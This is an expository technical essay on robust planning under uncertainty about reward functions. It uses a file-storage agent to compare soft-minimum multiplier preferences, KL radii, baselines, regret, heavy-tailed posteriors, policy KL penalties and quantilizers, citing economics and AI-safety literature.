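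The parameter θ is harder to infer from ordinary behaviour than from an experiment. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe a consumer who saves more because she doubts her model of her income. A more patient consumer with no doubts saves exactly as much. In their example, raising the quarterly discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995 has the same effect on consumption as adding the fear of a wrong model. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* explains that asset prices can distinguish doubt from patience, because only doubt raises the price of risk.

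Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, proves more generally that an observer cannot recover both the decision maker's original model and her preference parameters, even if the observer knows her worst-case model exactly. The storage example has a simple version of this ambiguity. An engineer who compresses the files herself instead of deleting them may have a θ below 28, or she may maximize the average and believe that C has a probability of 0.10. The urn experiments avoid the ambiguity because indifference between the colours fixes the probabilities at one half.

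### A tolerated shortfall

A designer may find it easier to state how much loss she would accept than to think about bets. By the guarantee for each hypothesis, a policy's return under hypothesis i falls below its score by at most θ log(1/p_i). If she tolerates a shortfall of s at probability p_i, she can set

θ = s / log(1/p_i)

For a shortfall of at most 3 under a hypothesis of probability 0.05, this gives θ = 3/3.0, or about 1. When Cautious is available, this value keeps the chosen policy's return under C at about 0 or higher. The agent selects Moderate, which returns 2.

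This method uses the units of the reward and needs no data on past draws. Its main fault is that it can be too strict. For example, a fourth policy might delete most old files but keep the folders likely to contain audit records, with returns of 10, 6 and 0.5. Its return under C is 2.5 points below Cautious's, which is within the tolerance, and its average is 8.5, compared with 6.5 for Moderate. At θ = 1 it scores 3.47, compared with 4.83 for Moderate, so the agent rejects it. If the engineer's only requirement is a return of at least 0 under C, she would do better to maximize the average and impose that limit directly.

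The choice of θ also sets the allowed shortfall for every other hypothesis. At θ = 1, it is 1.4 for a hypothesis as probable as B and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million hypothesis. If the engineer would accept a shortfall of at most 5 in the one-in-a-million case, she has to lower θ to 0.36, which also lowers the allowed shortfall for C to about 1.1. Covering more remote hypotheses therefore makes the agent more cautious about ordinary ones too.

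### A fixed KL radius

The designer can also fix how far the adversary may move and let θ adjust. This gives constraint preferences, and with a KL radius of η the score of a policy equals

max_θ [ V_θ(π) − θη ]

The maximizing θ is the value that the radius implies for that policy.

The designer can choose η by picking a probability α and setting η = log(1/α). In finance, the negative of the resulting score is called entropic value-at-risk. An adversary limited to a KL divergence of η can keep any set of hypotheses whose total probability is α, discard the others and rescale. The score is therefore at most the average return over any such set, including the set with the lowest average.

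With α = 0.9, η is 0.105. Aggressive scores 3.77 (implied θ of about 21) and Moderate scores 5.87 (implied θ of about 3.4). The agent selects Cautious when α is below about 0.16, Moderate when α is between about 0.16 and 0.986, and Aggressive when α is higher.

A fixed η needs no adjustment when the units of reward change. It also makes different models comparable, and QuantEcon recommends it for that purpose. In the consumption example, a 10% detection error corresponds to a total discounted KL divergence of about 2.8 in both models, although θ is 6.0 in one and 1.2 in the other.

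But a familiar value of α can make the agent more pessimistic than a designer might expect. At α = 0.05, the adversary can put all its weight on C, so Aggressive scores −20 and the agent follows the hard worst case. If C had a probability of one in a million, the adversary could still raise it to nearly a quarter. The limit on KL divergence doesn't penalize distortions within the ball, so the adversary uses all of it however unlikely the disaster is. A designer who chose the KL penalty because it discounts remote hypotheses would lose much of that benefit with this limit.

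### Is θ arbitrary?

A critic can say that these methods only replace an arbitrary θ with another arbitrary number, such as a 10% error rate, a tolerated loss or α. The usual reply is that a designer can't avoid choosing θ, since averaging amounts to setting it to infinity and maximin to setting it to zero.

The reply refutes the idea that either extreme is neutral, but it gives no reason to prefer θ = 10 to θ = 1. The extremes also have the advantage that neither needs rescaling when the units of reward change. Averaging (infinite θ) also satisfies the full independence axiom, which any finite θ violates. A designer who finds that axiom compelling and trusts the posterior has a principled reason to average.

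For a designer who doesn't trust the posterior that much, the arbitrariness matters only when it affects the decision. (In language-model training she could avoid an extra parameter by setting θ equal to the policy penalty, though that is also a choice.) For the storage agent, a tolerated shortfall of 3 under C, the unscaled Dutch median and a KL radius with α = 0.9 all lead to Moderate. The American median, and the Dutch median scaled up to the larger stakes, lead to Aggressive. The designer can calculate the thresholds before deployment and compare them with the values of θ she considers reasonable. If those values lie on both sides of a threshold, the agent should ask the engineer about the audit records before deleting anything.

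## What the set of reward hypotheses must supply

Even a well-chosen θ cannot correct a poor list of hypotheses. In the storage example, returns are in the same units under A, B and C, the list includes what the engineer meant, and no return is lower than −20. A list that a program infers from data may have none of these properties.

### One scale for different rewards

Economists usually apply multiplier preferences to states of the world that leave the decision maker's tastes unchanged. In Strzalecki's framework a single utility function values the prizes in every state, so $100 is worth as much to an investor in a boom as in a crash. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize varies with the state, as when an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Reward hypotheses are an extreme case, because they differ only in how they value outcomes. Using returns as the prizes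 lets us apply the axioms, but someone still has to establish that a point under A is worth the same as a point under C.

Preference data cannot establish this. Comparisons between outputs leave the zero point arbitrary, so adding 10 to every return under C doesn't change how well C explains the engineer's choices. The usual statistical model of such comparisons fixes a scale, but only relative to how consistently she chooses, so an engineer who answers carefully will seem to have more at stake than one who answers in a hurry. Observed behaviour can reveal even less, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves its optimal policy unchanged.

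Both kinds of change can alter what the storage agent does.

| Change to the returns under C | θ | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | 0.2 | Cautious (3.00) | Moderate (6.27) |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 10 | Moderate (6.43) | Aggressive (7.86) |

The first change would not affect an agent that maximizes the average, because it raises every policy's average by 0.5. A change of scale can affect such an agent too. If the returns under C were doubled, Moderate would have the highest average.

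The soft minimum reacts to the zero point because a shift in returns acts like a change in the posterior. Suppose we add k_i to every return under hypothesis i. The sum inside the logarithm becomes

Σ [ p_i exp(−k_i/θ) ] exp(−J_i(π)/θ)

The agent therefore ranks policies as if the returns were unchanged and each hypothesis's probability had been multiplied by exp(−k_i/θ), then renormalized. An error in the zero point matters more when the agent is more pessimistic (smaller θ). At θ = 10, adding 10 points to every return under C has the same effect as lowering its probability from 0.05 to about 0.019. At θ = 0.2, the same addition multiplies C's probability by about 2 × 10⁻²², which effectively removes C.

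The tilted posterior can reveal such an error. With the original returns and θ = 0.2, the adversary responds to Moderate by putting almost all its weight on C, under which the company needs the files for an audit. After the shift, the adversary puts 98% on B, under which staff occasionally look up an old document. A designer who sees this should suspect the zero point, because B is not the possibility she fears. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) recommends a check of this kind, taken from I. J. Good, who argued in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its least favourable distribution is also reasonable.

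### Measuring returns from a baseline

The simplest way to remove an arbitrary zero point is to choose a reference policy and, under each hypothesis, subtract its return from every policy's return. Any constant added to all the returns under one hypothesis then cancels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a baseline for their lava robot because its planner used the hard worst case. They prove that adding a constant to the features in the training environment leaves their inferred posterior unchanged, but the planner's choices depend on such constants. In their example, a robot chooses between two actions. If we shift the features so that the second action scores zero under every reward function, the robot chooses that action unless every sampled reward function favours the first.

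Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines before their main experiment. The first sets the reward of the starting state to zero, which inclines an uncertain robot to stay where it is. The second uses the average features the robot encountered when it followed the designer's proxy on the training maps, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce that behaviour. The third subtracts a soft maximum of the reward available over all possible paths. The second baseline worked best. The researchers think this is because the training and test maps were similar, and they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

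The training baseline also depends on which features the agent can distinguish. On the engineer's test server, the agent deleted many scratch files and no audit records. If "audit records deleted" is a separate feature, its baseline is zero and deleting them looks risky. If the only feature is the total number of files deleted, the baseline includes the scratch files, so deleting any file looks normal.

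When there are human demonstrations, the demonstrator's return can serve as the baseline. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares using this baseline with using the plain return. An agent was given one demonstration in a small grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The demonstrator had walked only on white cells, and the agent had to decide what to do in a corner the demonstration did not cover. The agent maximized conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst 5% of the posterior.

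With plain returns, the most cautious agent took a shortcut through a red cell because some sampled reward functions penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more. Under those functions, a short path limits the loss. With the demonstrator's return subtracted, the most cautious agent avoided red cells entirely, even though the posterior and the degree of caution were the same.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* explains the difference for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the agent and the demonstrator encounter a feature equally often, its unknown weight cancels, so risk comes only from features they encounter at different rates. The agent can still outperform the demonstrator by departing from her behavior on features that are very likely good or very likely bad under the posterior.

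In the storage example, the choice of reference policy can decide the outcome. These are the soft minimums at θ = 10.

| Subtracted from each return | Aggressive | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.69 | 6.43 | 3.00 |
| Cautious's return | −0.31 | 3.43 | 0 |
| Moderate's return | −1.99 | 0 | −3.56 |
| Aggressive's return | 0 | −1.83 | −5.61 |

Subtracting Cautious's return doesn't change the ranking in the original table, because Cautious returns 3 under every hypothesis. But if Aggressive is the baseline, Aggressive wins at every θ. It scores 0 against itself, and no other policy can score higher, because the soft minimum of a difference in returns can't exceed the average difference and Aggressive has the highest average return. The same is true of any baseline that maximizes the average return, however pessimistic the agent is.

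A baseline makes the agent cautious about departing from the reference policy, which helps only if that policy is safe. For example, an engineer who always deletes old files on scratch servers would be a poor reference for an agent working on live servers.

### Regret

A designer without a trustworthy reference policy can subtract the best return that any available policy achieves under each hypothesis. The shortfall is the policy's regret. Brown and colleagues use "baseline regret" for a different quantity, the shortfall from the demonstrator's return. In the storage example, the best returns are 10 under A, 6 under B and 3 under C.

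| Policy | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cautious | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The hard worst case now selects Moderate instead of Cautious. Cautious is only slightly better than Moderate under C but gives up a lot of reward under A, and regret takes both into account. The soft minimum of the negative regrets also selects Moderate for θ below about 18, and Aggressive above that.

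The disadvantage is that the ranking of two policies can depend on a third. Suppose the agent gains access to a cataloguing tool, which allows a policy called Index. Index frees no space but prepares every old file for the auditors, and it returns 0 under A and B and 10 under C. The best return under C rises from 3 to 10, so Moderate's largest regret becomes 8 while Cautious's stays at 7. Index has a largest regret of 10. The choice under the hard worst case therefore switches from Moderate to Cautious, although the agent never uses the new tool. The choice under the soft minimum switches in the same way when θ is below about 0.37.

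With plain returns this can't happen, because V_θ(π) depends only on the returns of π. It seems odd for an unused tool to reverse the ranking of Moderate and Cautious when the comparison between them is the same as before, though a defender of regret could say that under C the engineer would have lost more by not using Index. Regret also requires the agent to solve a separate planning problem for each hypothesis. The soft maximum that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested resembles a smoothed version of regret and also depends on which paths are available.

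### Equal stakes or a common unit

Subtracting a baseline fixes the zero point but not the scale. One way to fix the scale is to divide the returns under each hypothesis by their standard deviation across the available policies. For the three storage policies, the standard deviations are about 2.9 under A, 1.4 under B and 10.6 under C.

After this change, Aggressive's loss to Moderate under C is about twice its gain under A, down from about seven times. C would need a probability of about 0.25, instead of 0.09, for the average to favour Moderate. Equalizing the variance assumes that the same amount is at stake under every hypothesis, but the engineer included C because far more is at stake under it. The standard deviations also depend on the menu of policies, as regret does.

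Brown and colleagues instead scale every sampled vector of reward weights to length one. They justify this by noting that scaling a reward function does not change its optimal policy. That is true for an agent that follows a single reward function, but an agent that combines several must also know how much each one matters. Scaling the weights this way avoids dependence on the menu but makes the rewards depend on the units of the features. If a programmer counts deleted files in thousands instead of single files, the same weight vector describes a different reward.

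A better option, when possible, is to find two outcomes that each have the same value under every hypothesis. These might be clearing the temporary files and saving an hour of an engineer's time, since the value of her time depends little on what she wanted done with the old documents. The two outcomes fix the zero point and the unit, so the designer can express the loss of the audit records in hours of her time. This is easier than comparing different people's preferences, because all the hypotheses concern what one person or company wants. It still relies on the designer's judgement, and it fails if the value of either outcome differs between hypotheses.

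### A reward that is not on the list

The adversary can only reweight the listed hypotheses, so an omitted reward function has no effect on the score at any θ.

Suppose the engineer's actual intention is a fourth hypothesis, D. Some of the old files contain personal data that the company is legally required to erase. Under D, Aggressive returns 10, and Moderate and Cautious return −10 because both leave the data in place. An agent that considers only A, B and C will choose Moderate for most values of θ and Cautious for the lowest values. Pessimism about those three hypotheses leads it to avoid Aggressive, the only policy that does well under D.

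More data can make the problem worse. When the true reward function is missing, the posterior tends to concentrate on whichever listed function fits the data best, and the agent becomes less cautious even though it is wrong. (An ensemble of learned reward models whose members share an error has the same weakness.)

A hypothesis can also be left out by chance, because programs often represent the posterior by a sample of reward functions. If the storage agent drew 50 hypotheses, C would have about an 8% chance of being absent. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 samples. Even with that many independent draws, a hypothesis with probability one in a thousand would be absent about 14% of the time.

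The designer can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", but she then has to say what each policy would return if she wanted something she hasn't thought of. Giving every policy the same return has no effect on the ranking, because a hypothesis affects the multiplier rule's ranking only if it assigns different returns to different policies.

She could instead assume that irreversible actions would turn out badly. Suppose the catch-all takes a probability of 0.02 from A, and returns −40 for Aggressive and 0 for the other two policies. At θ = 50 and without the catch-all, the agent deletes the files, because deleting scores 7.00 and compressing scores 6.49. With the catch-all, it compresses them, because compressing scores 6.34 and deleting scores 5.40. But the result depends on the −40, which is a guess. The assumption would also be wrong under D, where keeping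 the files causes the harm.

A rich family of reward functions may protect the agent better than one extra hypothesis. In one experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 raw sensor features and no lava detector. Some weightings of those features penalize lava, so the robot could account for that penalty. They warn that the method still needs a prior that gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by red, green and blue colour values, a linear reward function probably could not represent what the designer wants.

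### A second layer around each hypothesis

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues address the corresponding problem for models of the environment. They call the models that a decision maker has reasons to consider "structured" and the nearby distributions "unstructured". The adversary is penalized for choosing an unstructured model according to its distance from the nearest structured one.

This protective layer is also limited, because in their main theorem the adversary can't assign positive probability to an event that every structured model rules out.

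To adapt the idea to rewards, the designer must first replace each R_i with a probability distribution over similar reward functions. A structured model is already a probability distribution, but a reward hypothesis is a single function, so it has no probabilities to which a second KL penalty could apply. Penalizing changes in the outcome probabilities would only address doubts about the environment.

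For linear rewards, let w_i be the weights under hypothesis i and let μ be the policy's expected feature counts minus those of a reference policy. The policy's return relative to the reference policy is then w_i · μ. If the cloud adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each weight, that return has variance s²‖μ‖². With a penalty of θ₁ inside the cloud, its soft minimum is

v_i = w_i · μ − s²‖μ‖²/(2θ₁)

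Every hypothesis has the same deduction, which grows with the square of the policy's distance from the reference policy. The soft minimum of the v_i with penalty θ is therefore V_θ(π), calculated from the returns relative to the reference policy, minus that deduction.

### Charging for distance instead of probability

Unlike a KL penalty, a transport penalty lets the adversary move probability to reward functions that were not on the list. The penalty depends on how far the adversary moves probability from one reward function to another, however improbable the destination was.

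Suppose moving one unit of probability from weights w_i to weights w costs κ‖w − w_i‖². The adversary can decide separately where to move the probability at each hypothesis, so it minimizes

w · μ + κ‖w − w_i‖²

The solution is w = w_i − μ/(2κ), and the minimum is w_i · μ − ‖μ‖²/(4κ). This equals the result for the Gaussian cloud if κ = θ₁/(2s²).

For example, suppose the distance from Cautious's feature counts is 6 for Aggressive and 2 for Moderate. With κ = 2 and Cautious as the reference policy, the deductions are 4.5 and 0.5. The plain averages fall from 7.5 to 3.0 for Aggressive and from 6.5 to 6.0 for Moderate, while Cautious stays at 3.0, so even an agent that averages over the hypotheses now selects Moderate.

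Used alone, the transport penalty does not account for disagreement between the hypotheses. It shifts them all in the same direction by the same amount, so the score depends only on their mean and the length of μ. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice, as they do with averaging. The designer could keep both penalties, using KL to cover doubts about the weights on the listed hypotheses and transport to cover rewards near them.

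She would also need a measure of distance between reward functions, which requires a common scale. If κ is too low, the agent will do little except follow the reference policy. At κ = 0, the adversary could choose any weights, and any policy whose feature counts differ from the reference policy's would score minus infinity.

Neither the Gaussian cloud nor the transport penalty can add a missing feature. If the agent's features count deleted files without recording which ones contain audit records, no choice of weights can express C, however far the adversary moves.

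### Losses without a lower limit

The soft minimum also requires that the probability of a return fall quickly as the return gets lower. A finite list of hypotheses always meets this requirement. Strzalecki meets it by considering only options with finitely many possible values, and Hashidate by assuming bounded utility. A posterior over continuous reward weights may satisfy neither condition.

Suppose a policy's return across the reward hypotheses has a Laplace distribution with mean m and scale b, which means that its density falls off exponentially on both sides of m. Evaluating the integral gives

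V_θ = m + θ log(1 − b²/θ²)

for θ above b, and minus infinity for θ at or below b. The table compares this with a Gaussian distribution that has the same variance, for m = 10 and b = 2.

| θ | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.60 | 9.59 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 8.85 |
| 2.5 | 8.40 | 7.45 |
| 2.1 | 8.10 | 5.01 |
| 2 | 8.00 | −∞ |

At θ = 10 the two distributions are almost indistinguishable, but a difference appears as θ approaches b. Under the Laplace distribution, the probability of a return more than x below the mean is ½exp(−x/b), so moving all the weight into that region incurs a penalty of θ(x/b + log 2) and lowers the expected return by more than x. If θ is below b, the reduction in return grows faster with x than the penalty does, so the adversary keeps moving the weight further down without limit.

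If the lower tail follows a power law, the probability of a return more than x below the mean falls roughly as x^(−a) for some positive a. Moving all probability to that region lowers the expected return by more than x, while the KL penalty grows only as θa log x. V_θ is therefore minus infinity at every finite θ. The worst case within a fixed KL radius is also minus infinity, because the adversary can move a shrinking amount of probability further and further down the tail.

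The rule then can't rank policies. If one policy returns 5 points more than another under every hypothesis, but both have power-law lower tails, both score minus infinity, so the agent is indifferent between them. Averaging would still identify the better one if the means are finite.

Such tails can arise from ordinary modelling choices. Linear regression with an unknown noise level is a textbook way to estimate reward weights from numerical ratings. With the standard priors it gives the weights a Student t posterior, whose tails follow a power law. A designer might also keep a penalty weight positive by giving its logarithm a Gaussian posterior. The resulting tail is lighter than a power law but still too heavy for any finite θ. (Heavy-tailed errors in a proxy reward cause a separate problem for a KL penalty on the policy.)

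Brown and colleagues give an example where the distribution has a tail like the Laplace distribution's. Replacing a factory machine's parts is expensive, and leaving them in place has an uncertain cost that follows a gamma distribution, with a longer tail for older machines. An agent that maximized the average never replaced any parts. The most cautious agent, which maximized CVaR over the worst 1% of the posterior, always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of younger ones.

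They note that the entropic risk measure could replace CVaR in their method. In this problem, the exact soft minimum is finite only if θ is large enough. For a cost the factory pays once, θ must exceed the scale parameter of the gamma distribution. A recurring cost raises this threshold because the same unknown cost counts many times in one return. With their discount factor of 0.95, a cost paid at every step counts 20 times, so θ must exceed 20 times the scale parameter.

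A program that works with samples may never reveal the problem, because the soft minimum of a finite sample is always finite. But the score keeps falling as the sample grows. For the Laplace distribution with b = 2 and θ = 1, it falls by about 2.3 points each time the sample grows tenfold. A designer can check for this by computing the score at several sample sizes before relying on the score.

### Limiting the losses

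One remedy is a different measure of risk. CVaR is finite whenever the mean is, and a chi-square penalty gives a finite score whenever the variance is finite. In the storage example, the choice under CVaR depends on the cutoff. Over the worst 5%, the score depends only on C, and CVaR selects Cautious. Over the worst 10%, C and B have equal weight, and CVaR selects Moderate, with a score of 4 against 3 for Cautious and −7 for Aggressive. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* points out that CVaR, unlike the entropic measure, is not differentiable everywhere, although training can still use an approximate gradient. The same paper considers a weighted sum of the average and the soft minimum, but this doesn't help with heavy tails, because the sum is minus infinity whenever the soft minimum is, unless the soft minimum has a weight of zero.

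Another remedy is to set a lower limit on returns. The score is then finite, but it may depend mainly on the limit. Suppose a policy returns 10, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it returns the lowest value allowed. At θ = 5 it scores 9.25 if the limit is −50 and −30.9 if the limit is −100. This dependence is reasonable if the limit represents something real, such as the total value of the company. But if a programmer chose the limit arbitrarily to avoid an error, that arbitrary number may determine the agent's choice.

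Brown and colleagues' unit-length weights also limit returns, which cannot exceed the length of the policy's vector of feature counts in absolute value. The agent can rank all its policies as long as those counts are bounded. But a convention about scale then limits how bad a catastrophe can be, and the worst it allows may be far too mild for a hypothesis like C.

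## A penalty on the policy compared with a penalty on the adversary

Language model developers already use a KL penalty, but they apply it to the model's policy instead of to an adversary's probabilities. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as starting from a base model and maximizing a learned reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from that model. The aim is to keep the trained model's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

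### The soft maximum

Suppose the agent may choose at random among several options, and write π(a) for the probability it gives to option a. A reference policy π₀ gives the probabilities it would use by default. If r(a) is the reward of option a, the agent maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

This is KL-regularized soft optimization. The policy penalty β is the price, in points of reward, of each unit of divergence from π₀. To find the best policy, define

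π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The same substitution as in the proof of the variational formula turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is β log Z.

These are the formulas for the tilted posterior and the soft minimum with one sign reversed. Replacing p with π₀, the returns with r, and θ with −β turns the soft minimum into β log Z, a soft maximum. The agent with a policy penalty softly maximizes over its actions, while the adversary softly minimizes over reward hypotheses. The soft maximum approaches the highest reward as β falls to zero and the average reward under π₀ as β grows.

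Suppose the storage agent's options are Aggressive, Moderate and Cautious, with average returns r of 7.5, 6.5 and 3. Suppose also that past engineers with similar requests deleted old files 10% of the time, compressed them 30% of the time and cleared only temporary files 60% of the time, so π₀ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). With β = 1, the products π₀(a) exp(r(a)) are 180.8, 199.5 and 12.1. Dividing by their sum gives the policy (0.46, 0.51, 0.03).

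Ortega and Lee interpret such a policy as the result of limited computation. The agent starts from π₀ and searches for the best option, but runs out of resources before finding it. On this reading, the penalty is unrelated to errors in the reward.

### The adversary hidden in the policy penalty

The same formula also has an adversarial reading. In this version, the adversary leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses alone and subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each option. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from the identity

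β · KL(π‖π₀) = max_Δ [ Σ π(a) Δ(a) − β ( Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) − 1 ) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β), so the maximum is at

Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Putting this back into the bracket gives the KL penalty. An agent that maximizes reward minus the penalty is therefore playing a game in which it picks π and the adversary then picks Δ to minimize

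Σ π(a) [ r(a) − Δ(a) ] + β ( Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) − 1 )

The last term is the penalty on the adversary, which grows exponentially with the size of a deduction. Ortega and Lee proved this for a single decision, and they point out that other penalties on the policy also have implicit adversaries. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to sequences of decisions, where the adversary adjusts the reward of every action in every state.

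For the storage agent at β = 1, the adversary makes these changes.

| | Aggressive | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference π₀ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Policy π | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Average return | 7.50 | 6.50 | 3.00 |
| Deduction, log(π/π₀) | 1.53 | 0.53 | −2.97 |
| Return after deduction | 5.97 | 5.97 | 5.97 |

The adversary lowers the reward of the options that the agent chooses more often than π₀ does, and raises the reward of the one it chooses less often. All three options then have the same reward, so the agent has no reason to change its probabilities. Ortega and Lee prove that this indifference always holds at the solution, and connect it to Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The indifference does not hold for a suboptimal policy.

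Brekelmans and colleagues show the effect in a small grid world where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the cell just left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With a weaker penalty, the adversary has less power and the agent's behaviour is nearly deterministic.

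The guarantee depends on writing the penalty as a divergence from π₀. Many algorithms instead use an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour without a reference policy. This gives the same best policy as a KL penalty towards a policy that assigns every action equal probability. But Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary implied by the entropy bonus can only raise rewards. Earlier researchers had concluded from this that a stronger bonus might make an agent less robust. With the KL form, a stronger penalty makes the agent more robust.

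### What this adversary cannot do

Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could translate its uncertainty about the reward into a policy penalty. How well this works depends on which changes to the reward the penalty covers. They show that the adversary may use any Δ that satisfies

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

For every such change, the agent's expected reward is at least its penalized score, here 5.97.

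Under this condition, no single term in the sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can deduct at most β log(1/π₀(a)) from option a. For Aggressive at β = 1, that is 2.30 points. But under hypothesis C, in which some old files are the only copies of audit records, Aggressive returns −20, which is 27.5 points below its average.

Because the exponential function is convex, the condition also implies that Σ π₀(a) Δ(a) is at most zero, so the adversary can't lower the average reward of the reference policy. The policy penalty's guarantee therefore holds only if the reference policy is at least as good as the reward function indicates. In the storage example, π₀ has an average return of 4.5 over the hypotheses but only 0.4 under C, so the guarantee doesn't cover C for any value of β. The agent's policy of (0.46, 0.51, 0.03) would return −8.1 if C were true.

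Each deduction depends only on how far π departs from π₀, so disagreement among the hypotheses has no effect on it. If the engineer confirmed a single reward function that gave 7.5, 6.5 and 3, the policy and the deductions would stay the same. An agent with only an adversary penalty at θ = 10 would switch from Moderate to Aggressive after this confirmation.

Raising β doesn't solve the problem either. Aggressive has the highest average return, so the agent always chooses it at least as often as π₀ does, and its probability never falls below 0.1. If past engineers had usually deleted old files, so that π₀ was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the policy at β = 1 would be (0.84, 0.16, 0.00), and the deduction for Aggressive would be only 0.34.

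### Using both penalties

A designer can include both penalties in one problem:

max_π min_q [ Σ_a π(a) Σ_i q_i J_i(a) + θ · KL(q‖p) − β · KL(π‖π₀) ]

Here J_i(a) is the return of option a under hypothesis i. For any fixed q, the agent's best policy is the soft optimum for the q-weighted average returns. For any fixed π, the adversary's best q is the tilted posterior. At the solution, π and q are best responses to each other.

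At θ = 10 and β = 1, the adversary chooses weights of about (0.63, 0.26, 0.11), which roughly doubles the probability of C. Under these weights, Aggressive averages 5.72, Moderate 6.20 and Cautious 3.00. Multiplying the exponentials of these returns by π₀ and rescaling gives a policy of about (0.16, 0.78, 0.06). Against that policy, the tilted posterior is again (0.63, 0.26, 0.11).

| θ | Aggressive | Moderate | Cautious | Adversary's probability of C |
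|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

With the adversary penalty, the probability of Aggressive can fall below its reference value of 0.1, which no value of β alone could achieve.

It doesn't matter whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. The objective is linear in π except for the subtracted KL term, which makes it concave in π. It is linear in q except for the added KL term, which makes it convex in q. Since π and q each range over all probability distributions on a finite list, max-min and min-max have the same value by the standard minimax theorem. Ortega and Lee make the same exchange for the policy penalty alone. The order mattered earlier, at θ = 10, because the agent had to commit to one of the three options, whereas here it randomizes.

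This is useful for computation, because a program can solve the adversary's side first by minimizing

β log Σ_a π₀(a) exp( Σ_i q_i J_i(a)/β ) + θ · KL(q‖p)

over q. That is a convex problem with one unknown for each hypothesis, however many options the agent has. The result assumes that the adversary picks q without knowing which option the agent will draw. An adversary that responded to each draw separately would be more powerful.

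Adding a policy penalty can make the agent less cautious. At θ = 10 with no policy penalty, the best mixture is about 6% Aggressive and 94% Moderate. With β = 1, the probability of Aggressive rises to 16%, because the penalty discourages concentrating on Moderate and pulls the agent towards a reference policy that deletes files 10% of the time.

### Two temperatures in planning

Physicists use "temperature" for a parameter that controls how sharply exponential weights favour the best option, so a problem with both β and θ has two temperatures. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) develops this two-temperature problem for an agent that knows the reward but is unsure how its actions change the environment. The paper uses reciprocals of the two penalties, with a negative sign for pessimism.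 In the notation used here, its method has two steps.

1. For each state and action, take a soft minimum over the possible models of the environment. This uses θ and gives a cautious value for the action.
2. For each state, take a soft maximum of those values over the actions. This uses β and π₀ and gives the value of the state.

The first step needs the values of the states that may come next, so the method repeats both steps until the values converge. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that they always converge to a unique solution, and that each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ. When β is zero and θ is infinite, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian planning. When β and θ are both zero, the agent plans for the worst model.

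One test of the method used a grid world with a goal worth 1 point, holes that subtract 1 point, and "chance tiles" that push the agent in an unknown direction. A pessimistic agent with a θ of 0.0025 avoided the chance tiles. With a policy penalty of about 0.33, its actions were fairly random, and it took a broad corridor where a stray step was less likely to end in a hole. With a policy penalty of about 0.09, it took a shorter, narrow corridor. Optimistic agents, for which the adversary becomes a helper, also took the broad corridor at the higher policy penalty and the narrow one at the lower, but they went through the chance tiles.

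In a second experiment, the agents updated their beliefs each time they entered a chance tile. A stronger policy penalty led to more exploration but could reduce an agent's reward in the long run, because the agent's choices stayed random even after it had learned how the tiles worked. The effect of θ, by contrast, disappears as the data remove the uncertainty.

The same difference applies to reward hypotheses. Suppose the engineer tells the storage agent that A is true and nobody will miss the old files. The adversary then has no probability to move, so θ has no effect. With β = 1 and the original π₀, the agent would still choose Moderate about 13% of the time.

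Grau-Moya and colleagues let the beliefs shift separately for every state and action, which does not match the penalized worst case as defined here. Separate shifts make sense for unknown dynamics but not for a single fact about what the engineer meant. If the adversary could respond separately to each storage option, the policy at θ = 10 and β = 1 would be about (0.01, 0.93, 0.06).

### Quantilizers

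A designer can also directly limit how far the policy departs from π₀. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The agent ranks its options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction f of the probability under π₀, and draws an option at random from that part. At f = 1 it follows π₀, and as f approaches zero it approaches always choosing the best option to which π₀ gives any probability.

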